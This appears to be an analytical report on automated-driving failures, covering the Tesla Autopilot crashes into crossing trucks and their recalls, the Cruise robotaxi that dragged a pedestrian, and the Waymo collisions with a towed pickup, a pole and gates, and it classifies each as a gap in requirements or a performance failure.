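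The NTSB separates Tesla's restrictions into "hard constraints", which the software imposed, and "soft constraints", which were advice to the driver. The driver's seat belt had to be fastened, and the car had to detect lane markings before Autosteer would start. The software also lowered the maximum cruise speed in some places. But road type was only a soft constraint, so a driver could use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

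Tesla could have made the software enforce the manual's restriction on road type. The Model S already combined satellite positioning, commercial map data and its camera's reading of speed signs to identify the type of road. Earlier in the Williston trip, the software had classed a two-lane road with no central divider as "non-preferred", so it limited the car to 5 mph above the speed limit. It classed US-27A as "preferred" and would have allowed up to 90 mph there. The manual's restriction was based on access, but the software seems to have classified roads by whether they had a central divider. A divider separates oncoming traffic, but trucks can still cross through its gaps.

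Crossing traffic had therefore been foreseen, and Tesla's engineers had a rough way to identify the roads where it occurs. But they had no requirement that the software use this information to keep Autopilot off those roads. The omission may well have been deliberate, since the restriction would have made Autopilot available on far fewer roads, and Tesla later defended its use on undivided roads.

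Automakers at the time could have drawn on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's 2016 argument that driving automation should enforce its own operating limits and not rely on users to do so.

### Did the vision system fail?

The Delray Beach crash could instead be called a performance failure. Tesla told the NTSB that the car's vision system did not consistently detect and track the truck as it crossed, and that the camera and radar never agreed on an object. Emergency braking required both sensors to agree. Yet the trailer was 53 feet long, had reflective tape along its lower edge, and is visible in the video from the car's forward camera.

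The design of the Model S offers some further support. According to the NTSB, its cruise control had a feature that braked for objects in the car's path that the camera could see but not classify as vehicles, as long as the radar also detected them. A trailer across the lane would seem to be such an object. If Tesla required the feature to work for any large obstacle, at any speed and from any angle, then the requirement was sound and the perception software did not meet it.

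Nobody outside Tesla has shown that the company required consistent tracking, and its statement about crossing traffic suggests it did not. Consistent tracking might not have saved the driver anyway, because the software would still have needed an instruction to brake hard at 69 mph for a vehicle moving across its lane, and Tesla said that its emergency braking was not designed for this. Poor tracking is probably best understood as a known technical limit, and a good reason for Tesla to keep Autopilot away from crossing traffic until the tracking improved.

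### Tesla's reply that the driver decides

During the investigation of another fatal Autopilot crash (Mountain View, California, 2018), Tesla told the NTSB that operating-domain limits do not apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment." Tesla considered Autopilot safe on both divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take control.

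The reply has merit because a Level 2 developer may leave crossing trucks to the human driver. Both highways were straight enough for an attentive driver to see the truck in time. On this view, the design did address crossing traffic by relying on the driver to brake, and the failure was the driver's.

But the design relied on the driver's attention without ensuring it. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and at tasks that require passive vigilance. The Model S checked for attention only by measuring turning force on the steering wheel, which shows where a driver's hands are but not where the driver is looking. Above 45 mph, the Williston car gave its first warning only after one to five minutes. Tesla's reply that the driver alone decides where Autopilot is suitable is also hard to reconcile with its manual, which lists places where it is not.

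The Delray Beach crash shows why better warnings could not fully replace a limit on where Autosteer runs. By 2019 Tesla had shortened the delay before its hands-off warnings, and at 69 mph the first one came after about 25 seconds without hands on the wheel. The driver had been using Autosteer for less than ten seconds when he died. His hands were off the wheel for 7.7 seconds, too short a time to trigger a warning even under a stricter European rule, adopted by 2017, that required a visual warning after 15 seconds. A limit on where Autosteer runs would have stopped him from engaging it on that road. He might still have looked away, but he would have had to steer.

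### The recommendation to restrict Autopilot

In September 2017, about eighteen months before the Delray Beach crash, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to add safeguards that limit driver assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked them to find better ways to sense whether the driver is engaged. By January 2020, the NTSB had rated the other five companies' responses to both recommendations acceptable. Tesla had not officially responded to either, according to the NTSB.

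After the Williston crash, Tesla released a software update in September 2016 that shortened the time before warnings. If a driver ignored three alerts, the software now locked them out of Autosteer for an hour or until they restarted the car. It also used road type, specifically whether a road was "preferred", but only to adjust the timing of the warnings, so drivers could still engage Autopilot anywhere with clear lane lines.

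The NTSB also asked NHTSA for a method to verify that manufacturers had installed such safeguards. NHTSA (2018) replied that it had no current plans for one and would use its authority if it found a defect trend. The board classed that response as unacceptable. Because the board cannot enforce its recommendations, its proposed requirement remained optional.

### Crashes into parked emergency vehicles

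A different kind of crash led NHTSA to investigate Autopilot again. In January 2018, a Tesla using the system hit the back of a fire truck that had stopped in Culver City, California, partly blocking the lane. The driver told the NTSB that he saw a large vehicle ahead of him move out of the carpool lane but did not see the fire truck. Similar crashes followed, and in August 2021 NHTSA opened an inquiry, citing repeated crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot struck stationary police, fire or other emergency vehicles attending earlier collisions.

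The crashes into parked vehicles are weaker examples of a specification gap than the crashes into crossing trailers. Tesla's emergency braking was supposed to recognise a stopped vehicle ahead in the same lane, such as a fire truck blocking a carpool lane. Restricting Autosteer to the limited-access highways for which Tesla intended it would not have helped, because carpool lanes are often on those highways. The speed of the car or the angle of the parked vehicle may have put some of the crashes beyond what the braking system was designed to handle, but a more natural first guess is that the system failed to work as designed.

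NHTSA did not try to settle this. It widened the inquiry to ask whether Autopilot kept drivers supervising, and reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It set aside 489 of them, for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver's fault. In NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the remaining 467 fall into three groups:

- 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard
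- 145 in which the car left a road with poor grip, such as a wet one
- 111 in which the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched Autosteer off

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal, killing 14 people, and foreseeable driver misuse appeared to have played a part in them. According to Storyfa's *Tesla Autopilot Was Uniquely Risky—and May Still Be*, government engineers looked closely at 109 of the frontal crashes, and in at least half of these the hazard had been visible for five seconds or more.

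NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. In 2017, the agency had asked mainly whether the technology worked as designed, but in the second inquiry it treated drivers' predictable inattention as something the design had to address. The inquiry's crash totals cannot show how often crossing traffic was involved, because the first group combines crossing trailers with parked fire trucks and other obstacles.

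### Recall 23V-838

On 12 December 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars, covering every model with any version of Autopilot. The company described the defect as controls that "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse." NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five problems and what Tesla did about each.

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
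| Drivers are confused about which features are on | An optional setting that starts Autopilot with one pull of the lever and makes an accidental steering override switch off cruise control as well as Autosteer |
| Drivers can engage Autopilot off-highway | Stricter checks on attention when approaching traffic controls off-highway |
| Drivers disengage as soon as Autopilot is on | More monitoring just after activation |
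| Drivers stop attending to the road | A one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements |
| Alerts are small and badly placed | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

The second row comes closest to the problem at Williston and Delray Beach, but the remedy does not fully address it. Drivers could still engage Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic, and the car would monitor them more strictly near traffic controls. Through traffic had no signals at either crash site, so a check that depended on traffic controls might never have started. The remedy wording quoted by Teslarati also covers use "outside controlled access highways". Under that wording, the extra checks would have applied on both highways, but drivers could still have used Autopilot there.

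The third remedy is more relevant to the Delray Beach crash, where the car last detected the driver's hands on the wheel about two seconds after he turned Autosteer on. Tesla later changed the sensitivity and timing of the hands-on-wheel check, and NHTSA asked why.

In April 2024 NHTSA closed the inquiry and on the same day opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall has fixed the defect. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists use "in environments the system is not designed for" among the matters under review. By then the agency knew of 20 crashes in cars that had the update, and in nine of them the car hit something in its path. The crash count alone was not enough to tell whether the crash rate had changed, since that also requires the miles driven, and NHTSA asked Tesla for those figures. In the agency's own tests with the cabin camera covered, the sequence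 of driver warnings started the same way after the update as before. Owners also had to turn on the single-pull setting themselves and could turn it off, even while driving.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) reports that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, had received the software update by the end of 2025. This figure does not measure whether drivers became more attentive or stopped using Autopilot on unsuitable roads.

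The status of the recall query in late 2026 is unclear. Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026) lists five federal investigations into Tesla that were open in April, and the query does not appear to be among them. The list is unofficial, so it cannot establish whether NHTSA has closed the query or what it decided.

A newer investigation also concerns operating conditions. NHTSA is examining whether Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, can detect and respond properly to reduced visibility on the road. In March 2026 the agency moved the case to the stage that usually precedes a recall and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

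### The crossing-trailer crashes under the three tests

Both crashes involved a gap under the coverage test. Tesla had correctly identified that Autopilot should not be used on roads with cross traffic, but it addressed this restriction to customers. A test team could easily have checked a requirement that the car prevent Autosteer from starting on a road without controlled access, and the cars' behaviour shows that no such requirement was in force.

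The compliance test has the same result for Williston. A Model S that did everything Tesla had described would have held its speed at 74 mph and hit the trailer, and NHTSA's 2017 finding supports this. The result for Delray Beach is less certain because the car tracked the truck poorly. If Tesla had an unpublished requirement that the car detect and brake for crossing trucks, a compliant Model 3 might have stopped, but Tesla's account of its braking system suggests it had no such requirement.

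The remedy test is harder to apply here. From 2016 to 2023 Tesla mostly added warnings, lockouts and suspensions. The recall did not improve the car's detection of crossing vehicles, so it does not support the reading that the crashes were performance failures, but it did not add the missing road restriction either. Tesla's remedies imply a different gap, in the requirements for keeping a driver attentive, which the NTSB had also identified.

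Williston and Delray Beach are therefore best classified as cases of a known limit that nothing enforced, combined with human failures, since the truck drivers did not yield and the car drivers were not watching. At Delray Beach, the system may also have failed to track the truck, but without Tesla's internal requirements that part should be classified as "unknown".

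## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian

Unlike Tesla, a robotaxi developer can't rely on a driver to take over, so it has to specify what the car does even in the seconds after a crash. On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing the street. The impact threw her in front of an empty robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi hit her, stopped with her underneath, then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

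Cruise had written a rule for what the car should do after a collision, although the case is often described as if no such rule existed. The rule would have kept the car still if the software had identified the type of collision correctly. But it also had a gap that would have mattered in a slightly different crash.

Most of the public evidence comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the robotaxi's data. Cruise (2024) released the reports together, with large parts of Exponent's analysis blacked out. Exponent relied on data and documents from Cruise, and its scope excluded the company's wider safety practices. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman merged the timelines of both reports and recommended assuming that the reports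 present Cruise as favourably as possible.

### The crash second by second

The two cars had been waiting side by side at a red light on Cyril Magnin Street, where it meets Market Street, with the robotaxi in the right-hand lane. When the light turned green, both accelerated across Market Street towards a crosswalk on the far side. The times below count from the moment the robotaxi's front bumper touched the woman.

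| Seconds | Pedestrian | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | Approaches the junction on foot | Starts tracking her as a pedestrian |
| −7.9 | Enters the far crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal | Accelerates through about 5.5 mph |
| −7.7 | Crosses the robotaxi's lane | Predicts that she will clear the lane |
| −5.3 | Leaves the robotaxi's lane | Reaches about 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic | Reaches about 15 mph |
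| −2.9 | Takes the Nissan's impact at 21.7 mph | Travels at 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | Tumbles over the Nissan | Tracks her only intermittently from here on |
| −0.78 | Lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Travels at 18.4 mph without braking |
| −0.41 | Lies in the lane | Predicts a collision with an unidentified object |
| −0.25 | Lies in the lane | Starts to brake and steer right, at 19.1 mph |
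| 0 | Takes the robotaxi's impact | Travels at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Goes under the left front wheel | Brakes hard |
| 1.78 | Lies under the car | Stops |
| 1.83 | Lies under the car | Starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Resists the car's motion with her body | Detects a mismatch between its wheels and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | Lies with her legs under the left rear wheel | Comes to rest |

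Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* points out that this leaves the functional insufficiencies covered by ISO 21448 as the remaining explanation.

The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was in its lane. A learned prediction model had correctly forecast that she would leave the lane before the car arrived. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) still considers the acceleration inconsistent with the California Vehicle Code, which requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down. The code also allows "any other action" needed to protect the pedestrian, so it is debatable whether the car violated it. It is not public whether Cruise required its cars to slow down in this situation. Slowing would have given the car more time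 to respond when the woman came back into its lane.

The robotaxi's handling of the Nissan is clearer evidence of a gap in the requirements. About 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi's own impact, the paths it predicted for the Nissan and the woman were already consistent with a collision between them. According to Exponent, the software checked both paths for conflicts with the robotaxi's planned route, but not for conflicts with each other. It was tracking both accurately at the time, so the weakness was not in perception. Koopman infers that the software had no way to represent a crash between two other road users, which would mean the situation was missing from the requirements.

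Cruise staff later called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that it is quite foreseeable for a car to knock a pedestrian into the next lane.

Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might have hit the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation of stopping distance. By that calculation, the software had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid her completely. She landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before contact, and the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before she landed. If the robotaxi had started braking hard at any point in those 2.1 seconds, it should have stopped short of her, assuming she landed in the same place.

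The comparison with human drivers is more convincing. Exponent allows a driver 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, plus 1.1 to 1.2 seconds of braking. The total is longer than the 2.9 seconds between the two impacts, so most people would probably have hit the pedestrian too.

Even without anticipating the first crash, the robotaxi could have hit the pedestrian less hard. It sent its first braking command about half a second after she entered the lane and had slowed by only 0.5 mph before impact. Koopman links this delay to the trade-off between reacting quickly to real obstacles and avoiding braking for false alarms. Uber had faced the same trade-off when it added the one-second pause that contributed to the Tempe crash.

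### Three errors that led to the pullover

Exponent traces the car's second movement to a series of errors. A news story in Carrier Management (2024) summarises them as mistakes about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was.

The first error concerned the woman's position. Just before contact, she was on the ground so close to the front of the robotaxi that its lidars had only one raised leg in view, bent outwards towards the next lane. The collision detection system located a collision from the tracking data available immediately beforehand. In this case, the data placed her at the side of the car instead of in front of it.

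The system therefore classified a frontal collision as a side impact. Cruise had assigned that kind of side impact a milder response, so the software selected an "outermost lane stop", which moves the car to the edge of the road, instead of an "emergency stop", which would have kept it where it was.

The car did not need to move even for an outermost lane stop. It already met the manoeuvre's location requirement because it was in the outermost lane, with only a bike lane to its right. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and started looking for another. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise had programmed its cars to continue this search for up to 100 feet or one full block.

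With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite the wrong classification, but only by luck, because the same mistake in any other lane would still have made the car start pulling over. In its summary of the findings, Cruise calls the map error a contributing factor but not a leading cause. Koopman adds that mapping errors are inevitable, so a design has to tolerate them.

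Exponent found that the software's failure to keep recognising the woman as a pedestrian made no difference to the pullover. When choosing how to respond to a collision, Cruise's software treated every object other than a motor vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle. It was therefore already treating the collision as one with a person when it made the car pull over.

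Once the car was moving again, its left side camera still showed the woman's feet and lower legs. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them. Koopman suspects that Cruise had not trained it on images of legs sticking out from under the car.

A check designed for mechanical trouble ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, and the left rear wheel began turning at a different speed from the other wheels. The software treated this as a loss of driving ability and stopped the car. The stop took three seconds from a speed of no more than 7.7 mph, although Exponent describes it as immediate. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* explains that Cruise's definition of this stopping mode calls for gradual slowing.

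### The rule for what to do after a collision

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with NHTSA a month after the crash as recall 23E-086, describes a rule for what the car did after a collision. The car would pull over out of traffic after many collisions and stay still after others, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was, and how severe it seemed.

According to Exponent's account, the software ranked each collision by the likelihood of injury. It divided the objects a car might hit into two groups: vulnerable road users, and vehicles or other large objects. It also classified the impact as front, rear, left or right. The tables of the resulting responses are blacked out.

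The recall filing describes the defect as pulling over when "a pullover is not the desired post-collision response". Cruise wrote this after the crash, so "desired" might refer to what the company wanted by then rather than what it had required before. Exponent's analysis supports the view that Cruise had already required a different response, because it found that the car would have made an emergency stop if it had correctly identified the frontal collision with the woman.

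Notes that Cruise employees made on 3 October, before a meeting with NHTSA, also confirm that Cruise had designed a response for collisions it considered minor. The employees' prepared explanation was that remote assistance staff had characterised the crash as a minor collision, for which the design allowed a pullover. The staff's label cannot explain what the car did, since the car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping, before anyone could have assessed the scene.

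The dragging was mainly a performance failure under the compliance test, because a robotaxi that correctly identified the frontal impact and followed Cruise's rule would have stopped and stayed where it was.

Unless the blacked-out tables contain an exception, however, the rule itself made no provision for a person under the car. It used the direction of the impact to decide whether moving was safe, and assumed that someone hit by the side of the car would not be in its way afterwards. That assumption is wrong, because a pedestrian or cyclist who strikes the side can still fall under the rear wheels. A car with perfect perception could then follow the rule exactly and drag the person.

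A response also seems to have been missing at the component level. Cruise's software cautiously treated objects it could not identify as people, but the published account describes no similar default for an object whose position was uncertain. If the software had assumed the worst case whenever it lacked a reliable track, it would have treated the impact as frontal and kept the car still.

According to Koopman, somebody at Cruise had decided that moving the car after a side impact was acceptable. He suspects that criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic influenced the decision. Exponent explains only that the manoeuvre was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition (a stable stop) away from active traffic. Cruise's detailed justification is redacted.

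Cruise's engineers seem to have written this rule by hand, since Exponent reviewed documents that defined the parameters for the car's response to collisions. A reviewer could have read the rule before the crash and asked what would happen if a person was under the car. The learned parts of the software contributed by giving the rule poor information.

### What would have prevented the dragging

Exponent and Koopman agree on most of the facts but draw different lessons from them. Exponent looked for a root cause and identified one, the vehicle's misclassification of the collision as a side impact. Its account implies that better tracking near the bumper would have led to a correct classification and prevented the dragging.

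Koopman argues that the car had enough reason to stay stopped without knowing exactly how it had hit the pedestrian. She had been a few feet away, another car had just struck her, and the software had then lost track of her. In his view, a vehicle should not move after a crash until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be underneath it. He also recommends waiting for remote assistance before moving, and thinks a safety driver in the car would have prevented the dragging.

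The difference matters because the next crash will probably have a different geometry. The table shows what each change would do, based on the published descriptions of the software.

| Change | On 2 October 2023 | If a person hit by the side of the car fell underneath |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tracking and classification of the impact | Car stays still | Car may pull over and drag the person |
| Correct lane edge in the map | Car probably stays still | Depends on the lane |
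| Recognition of legs in the side cameras | Car stays still, or stops sooner | Works if the legs are in view |
| No movement until every nearby person is accounted for | Car stays still | Car stays still |
| Waiting for remote assistance | Car stays still until an assistant approves a move | Same |

Koopman's rule covers more cases because it does not depend on the software classifying the impact correctly. It also treats lost tracking, which the software handled badly, as a reason for caution. A test team could test the rule with a dummy that leaves the sensors' view before an impact, and get a clear pass or fail.

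One objection to the rule is that it would leave more robotaxis standing in traffic, where they can cause a second crash. In the months before the Cruise crash, San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting emergency scenes. Koopman accepts that moving out of the way quickly is desirable, but thinks the uncertainty after a collision justifies a brief wait.

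A rule that kept the car still after it hit a pedestrian would probably have blocked streets only rarely. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency's closing summary of its investigation into Cruise (PE23-018), covers 2,759 reports that Cruise identified about its cars' behaviour around pedestrians and after collisions. Only five involved a collision with a pedestrian, and three of those caused injuries. The rule would have blocked streets more often if it also applied to unidentified objects, as Cruise's assumption about vulnerable road users implies, because some of those would be debris.

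Waiting for remote assistance is a limited safeguard because it depends on what the assistant can see. Cruise's remote staff worked in Arizona, did not continuously supervise the driving, and could intervene only when the car requested help. After this crash, the car requested help but started pulling over without waiting for a response. According to Cruise's notes from an internal review, one assistant saw the woman land on the hood and could hear bumps, while another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them, and Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation never established exactly what the team saw.

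If the notes are accurate, an assistant would have had good reason to keep the car where it was. But Cruise first classified the crash as minor and took about two hours to raise the severity to the highest level, so an assistant with the same understanding might have approved the pullover.

### The end of Cruise's robotaxi service

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In meetings that day with NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, Cruise's representatives tried to show the full video over a poor internet connection and did not mention the dragging aloud. The company also left it out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm whose clients were Cruise and GM, blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgment, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's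 Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's report has nothing on GM's internal discussions. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Koopman thinks the suspension was arguably more a response to the lack of disclosure than to the crash. Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days after the suspension. Its chief executive left, and it cut 24% of its workforce. Cruise had ceased operations by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025.

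### The recall and the untested update

The recall covered 950 driving systems. The affected software dated back to October 2021, so the rule may have been in use for two years before this crash exposed the problem.

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. They wanted to make the cars better at detecting pedestrians underneath the vehicle or outside the area closest to it. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, citing the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case".

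Cruise then spent about three weeks reviewing past driving data and running simulations to find out how often the problem might recur. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That made the problem rare for Cruise, which had driven a little over five million miles in total. But the same rate would produce between 2 and 20 such collisions over 200 million miles, the distance Waymo had reported by August 2026, so a large fleet should expect situations that are edge cases for one car.

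Cruise responded by updating the collision detection subsystem. It said that the robotaxi would have remained stationary on 2 October with the update. Cruise installed the update on test cars with human supervisors and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before resuming service.

Little public evidence supports Cruise's claim that the updated car would have stayed still. Cruise used the simulations described in the recall filing to estimate how often the problem could recur, and it did not describe any test of the update itself. Cruise may well have replayed the crash data through the new software, as Uber did after Tempe. But a successful replay would show only that the update could handle one position of the woman's body in front of one car. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it repeated Cruise's claim and reported no test of its own. By then, none of Cruise's driving software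 was in use on public roads.

Cruise described the remedy only as an update to the subsystem, which also limits the remedy test. If the update only improved how the subsystem classified impacts, that would support treating the dragging as a performance failure. If it stopped the car from moving after any collision with a person, Cruise would have added the missing requirement. The company's description could mean either or both.

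## Waymo's towed pickup, utility pole and flooded road

Cruise's rule for collisions assumed that a person hit by the car's side would be out of its path. Three Waymo recalls involve similarly doubtful assumptions about a pickup behind a tow truck, a utility pole and a flooded lane. In each case the robotaxi detected what was ahead, but its software misjudged it or responded wrongly. Nobody was hurt. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo's short recall filings.

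### The pickup that two robotaxis hit

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in a two-way center turn lane, which Waymo calls improper, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane on the right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that travel lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept driving, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed.

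Waymo recalled the software on 444 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the company says its software may have wrongly predicted the motion of a towed vehicle whose rearmost axle had a "significant steer angle". Such a vehicle stays at an angle to the tow truck instead of lining up behind it.

An ordinary trailer has fixed wheels, so it swings back into line after a bend. A pickup towed backwards with its rear end raised rolls on its front wheels, which can steer. If those wheels point to one side, the pickup swings out until they line up with the direction of travel, and stays there. If the steering angle is δ and the rolling wheels are a distance L from the hitch, they run L sin δ to the side of the hitch. With an illustrative angle of 20° and distance of 4 metres, the offset is about 1.4 metres, which could easily put part of the pickup in the next lane.

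Waymo doesn't disclose the path its software predicted. Its emphasis on the pickup's persistent angle suggests that the software expected the pickup to straighten out, as a trailer would, which would soon have cleared the lane ahead. That assumption is right for most towed vehicles, which may be why nobody had noticed it.

Waymo called encounters with such a combination "exceptionally rare", yet two of its cars hit the same pickup within minutes. The collisions were linked because both cars ran the same faulty software and could misjudge the pickup in the same way. Human drivers vary much more in how they react to an odd obstacle. An estimate of how rarely a fleet meets an unusual vehicle can therefore understate the number of collisions, since one such vehicle may pass several robotaxis.

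### Cruise's collision with an articulated bus

Earlier in 2023, Cruise had recalled the software on 300 vehicles after a similar error. On 23 March, one of its robotaxis ran into the back of an articulated bus (two sections connected by a flexible joint) in San Francisco. The robotaxi was moving at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report.

According to Cruise's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the robotaxi detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out from a stop. As the bus moved into the robotaxi's lane, the rear section hid the front one, and then the bus slowed. The software predicted the bus's movement as if the hidden front section were still moving forward and the rear section would follow, so the robotaxi braked too late.

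Cruise's software correctly assumed that the rear of a bus follows the front, but it misjudged what the hidden front section was doing, even though the slowing rear section was in plain view. Waymo's software probably made a different error, by assuming that a towed vehicle always ends up behind the vehicle pulling it.

The bus collision looks more like a performance failure. A requirement to brake for a slowing vehicle ahead would have covered it, and Cruise very likely had one. Cruise also traced the problem to a software release of 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash. The release may have broken something that used to work, but Cruise does not report whether earlier versions handled the same manoeuvre correctly.

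### A pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car on its way to pick up a passenger in Phoenix pulled over in an alley and drove into a wooden utility pole. The poles in the alley stood at street level, inside yellow lines, according to The Drive's *Waymo recalls robotaxis to give telephone poles a higher damage score* (2024).

Waymo recalled the software and maps on 672 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for this kind of collision:

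- The pole, or a similar permanent object, stood within the road's boundaries, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the object a low "damage score".
- The object was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo doesn't explain in the filing how the car used the damage score. Planning software commonly compares possible paths by adding up their costs, and a damage score would fit into such a calculation. A simplified version, which is not Waymo's published formula, is:

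cost of a path = Σ (probability of hitting object *i* × damage from hitting it) + cost of delay, discomfort and obstruction

Such a planner needs the damage term so that a robotaxi doesn't brake or swerve for objects it can safely drive through, such as leaves and plastic bags. Suppose one path is certain to touch an object, and a second path stops short of it but carries a penalty of 5 for the delay. If the object's damage score is 1, the planner chooses the first path and drives into it. If the score is 1,000, the car stops. A car can therefore detect a pole and locate it accurately but still hit it if the pole's damage score is too low.

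Poles usually stand behind a curb. If the map marks the curb as a hard road edge, the car stays away from the pole whatever the pole's damage score, so a test on an ordinary street might never reveal that the score is too low. In Safe Autonomy's *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), Koopman bets that the car could have driven down the centre of the alley without trouble, and that pulling over exposed the problem. He argues that developers need to validate every mode of operation, including unusual ones. He also asks how a low score for utility poles could have gone unnoticed in peer review, simulation and road testing.

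Koopman believes the software correctly recognised the pole but had a setting that made hitting any utility pole acceptable, though he describes this mechanism as speculation. The filing gives some reason to doubt that the setting applied to every pole, because it lists the low score as a separate condition, which would be redundant if all poles had low scores. The perception system may instead have estimated a score for each object and scored this pole too low.

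The classification depends on how the pole got its low score. If engineers had given all poles a low score, the component's requirements contained a wrong assumption. If a learned model was supposed to give poles a high score and underestimated this one, the error was a performance failure. The Robot Report describes the software update as correcting an error in how the low score was assigned, which fits either explanation.

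Waymo told the same outlet that the recall addressed "a mapping and software issue". Koopman replies that the map contained no error, because the whole surface of the alley was drivable apart from the poles, and he considers the map change only a workaround. Waymo wrote in its filing that its map updates would ensure the map "meets Waymo specifications" by including a hard road edge near poles. Waymo gives no date for those specifications, so it is unclear whether the old map failed to meet a sound requirement or Waymo added a missing one after the crash.

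### Gates and chains

In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software on 1,212 vehicles over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Some of these collisions happened before the pole crash, so they were not a return of the pole problem. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the agency opened an investigation on 13 May 2024, eight days before the pole crash. The agency cited seven collisions, the earliest from December 2022. Waymo later told it about nine more, the last on 11 December 2024.

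Waymo attributes these collisions either to how its software detected the barrier or to how the software responded after detecting it, but doesn't state how many had each cause. A thin chain across a road is hard to detect, and missing one would ordinarily be a performance failure. Detecting a gate and driving into it anyway would be more like the pole collision, especially if the software had given the gate a low damage score too. The 2025 filing doesn't mention damage scores.

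The recall for the pole covered "pole or pole-like permanent objects". Waymo finished that software update in June 2024, but the release that addressed gates and chains did not start reaching the fleet until November. Waymo says its safety staff had identified these barriers as an area for improvement before NHTSA began its investigation, and that updates were in progress. It is not clear whether this was the same weakness that the pole recall addressed.

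Waymo said the release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, a more modest claim than Cruise's statement that its bus collision would not recur. The last reported collision happened while Waymo was still installing the release across its fleet, so it does not show whether the new software failed.

### The case for calling the pickup and pole performance failures

The strongest argument is that general rules would have been specific enough to test. A test team could use a tow truck and a pickup to test "do not run into a slower vehicle that is partly in your lane", and an alley to test "do not drive into a solid post". Neither rule needs to list every kind of towing arrangement or post. Waymo's requirements are not public, but as a robotaxi developer it almost certainly had equivalent rules.

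| Incident | Coverage test | Compliance test | Remedy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | A general rule probably applied, though perhaps no rule for towing at an angle | A car that met the general rule would have kept clear | Software update, details not public |
| Articulated bus | A rule to brake for slowing vehicles probably applied | A car that met the rule would have stopped in time | Software update, details not public |
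| Utility pole | A rule against hitting solid objects probably applied | A car that met the rule would have stopped or steered away | Changes to the software's response to poles and to the map |
| Gates and chains | A general rule probably applied | A car that met the rule would have stopped | Software updates that reduced collisions |

The pickup's unusual motion is a weak excuse, because the robotaxi did not need to predict it precisely. Both vehicles were travelling in the same direction at similar speeds, and part of the pickup was already in the robotaxi's lane. Keeping a safe distance from the pickup's current position would have been enough until the prediction became more certain.

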